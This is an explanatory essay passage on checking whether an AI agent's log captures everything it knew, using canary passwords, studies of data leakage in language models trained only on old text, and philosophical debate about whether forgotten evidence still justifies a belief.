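A correct password practically proves that the log is incomplete, while a correct city is no reason to doubt it. The result for the door code depends heavily on how likely an incomplete log seemed beforehand. If that probability were one in 100,000, a correct code would raise it to only 9%. To test a log, someone could therefore plant long random passwords in places the agent shouldn't be able to reach, and watch for them in its output.

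The second condition also covers entries that reveal a fact indirectly. Suppose the log contains a fingerprint of the door code, computed by a known method from the four digits alone. An agent with a programming tool can compute the fingerprints of all 10,000 codes and see which one matches. If the log instead contained a long, well-designed fingerprint of the 128-bit password, the agent would have no practical way to recover the password.

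It is hard to know how well an uninformed agent would do on facts like the meeting city. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. They scored each model by how often it rated a high-growth quarter above a low-growth one, so guessing would score 0.5. A model whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it couldn't have read about. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute such scores to general associations with dates and periods. They therefore give the same questions to a model suspected of remembering the answers and to models that can't know them, and compare the scores. An investigator could likewise compare the agent with a similar one that definitely never received the memo.

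Later text can also reveal an outcome without mentioning it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses the example of whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. Articles written afterward about layoffs or shop closures would differ depending on whether there had been a recession, so a model trained on them could learn something about the answer even if none of them stated it. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes how fact-checking systems can get hindsight from their weights and, separately, from search results published after the claim. Without any documents, a model still judged 75.3% of the claims correctly, though it may have relied partly on how the claims were worded.

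### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models only on text from before a certain date to study how the models reason about later events. These projects test both conditions on a large scale. The training corpus is the record, and the model should know nothing about what happened after the cutoff date.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues used a program to find and remove documents containing anachronisms. Even so, an earlier version could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president, and the released model knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. A model trained only on text from before 1931 might have guessed that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president, but it could hardly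 have guessed the names of his laws. Levine and colleagues say such information can get in through modern documents with the wrong date in the catalog and through modern introductions or footnotes in old books.

Information can also reach a model from outside its corpus. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to grade talkie's answers during later training, and after this training, a smaller version of talkie wrote in the style of online lists.

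Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced particular leaks to their likely sources. Their model, TypewriterLM, was supposed to know nothing after 1913, but it correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. The corpus contained this fact in a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The catalog listed later volumes under that year. An earlier version of the model knew about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a journal of the House of Representatives that the catalog dated to 1789. The researchers haven't found the source of a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

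Such leaks were rare in tests of several of these models on historical events. At most 0.1% of the answers about events after a model's cutoff gave the right year along with further correct details, and at most 0.9% gave any correct information beyond what was in the question. But the models also failed most questions about events before their cutoffs. The TypewriterLM version with the most exact answers met the stricter standard for only 6.2% of the earlier events. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, leaked nothing but also met that standard for none of the earlier events. If a model can't answer questions about information it did receive, its failure to answer questions about later events is weak evidence that it never received information about them.

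Checking the documents directly is also difficult. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, built a corpus of Polish text from 1800 to 1918. By checking where items came from, Kocur found 40 suspicious ones, including scans from a lending collection of modern books. The catalog's date field had flagged none of them. Searching the text for later years causes false alarms, since a document from 1908 might mention a loan due in 1968. After training, Kocur found 90 documents that were certainly too recent, mostly modern translations. They made up only 0.04% of the corpus, but a single sentence is enough to state a fact, and these documents contained about nine megabytes of text.

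### Whether forgotten evidence still counts

Suppose the office agent reads a reliable email, saves the note "This client prefers Lisbon", and then loses access to the email. The log still shows that the note had a good source, but philosophers disagree about whether a forgotten source can still justify a belief.

We forget how we learned most of what we believe, yet many of these beliefs still seem justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* calls this the problem of forgotten evidence. Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people generally can't keep track of their original reasons and shouldn't try to. On this view, we shouldn't give up a belief merely because we have forgotten our reasons for it.

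Alvin Goldman took such cases as evidence that justification depends partly on the past. On Goldman's theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process formed it and a reliable memory has kept it, even if the person can't say where it came from. If justification depended only on the present, Goldman argued, beliefs would lose any justification they got from the past, and we would have far fewer justified beliefs.

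In *Historical versus current time slice theories in epistemology*, Thomas Kelly uses two cases to argue that a belief's history matters to whether it is justified. Two diners each want to leave a 20% tip. One has a bill of $15.50 and correctly gets $3.10 by doubling 10%. The other has a bill of $13.50 but makes a mistake and also gets $3.10. Both then forget the bill, which leaves their states of mind the same in every relevant way. Kelly thinks that only the first diner's belief is justified, and the difference can only lie in the past.

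Defenders of present-state theories, also called time-slice theories, reply that a person who has forgotten the evidence for a belief usually still has some reason to hold it. Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, appeal to the experience of remembering, which can itself be a reason to believe. This doesn't obviously cover beliefs we aren't currently thinking about, so some philosophers add that being able to recall something is enough. *About Time (and Place and Memory)*, a recent defense of a present-state theory, argues that if $3.10 seems right to both diners, both have the same justification. It also argues that future events can't affect whether a belief is justified now, and that the past is not relevantly different from the future. Goldman's supporters could answer that the past is different because it produced the belief. Present-state theorists accept that the past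 shaped our present evidence, but hold that only the present evidence counts.

Under the runs-and-systems definition, what an agent knows depends on its present local state rather than its past. If the two diners could be in the same local state, then anyone in that state might have made the mistake, so neither diner knows that $3.10 is the right tip. The same is true of an agent whose notes contain only "Tip: $3.10". If the agent had kept its calculation, its local state would differ between the two cases, and it could check the result.

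The dispute matters most when an agent has lost a reason for doubt. Suppose the software's summary drops a warning that Memo 1 contains an error, and the agent then books flights to Lisbon. On a present-state theory, the agent's belief may be reasonable, because nothing it still has counts against the memo. On some historical theories, the lost warning still counts against the belief. An investigator can use the log without settling this, because the log can show that the warning arrived and that the summary left it out. That would be a good reason to check the summarizing software for a fault before blaming the decision to book the flights.
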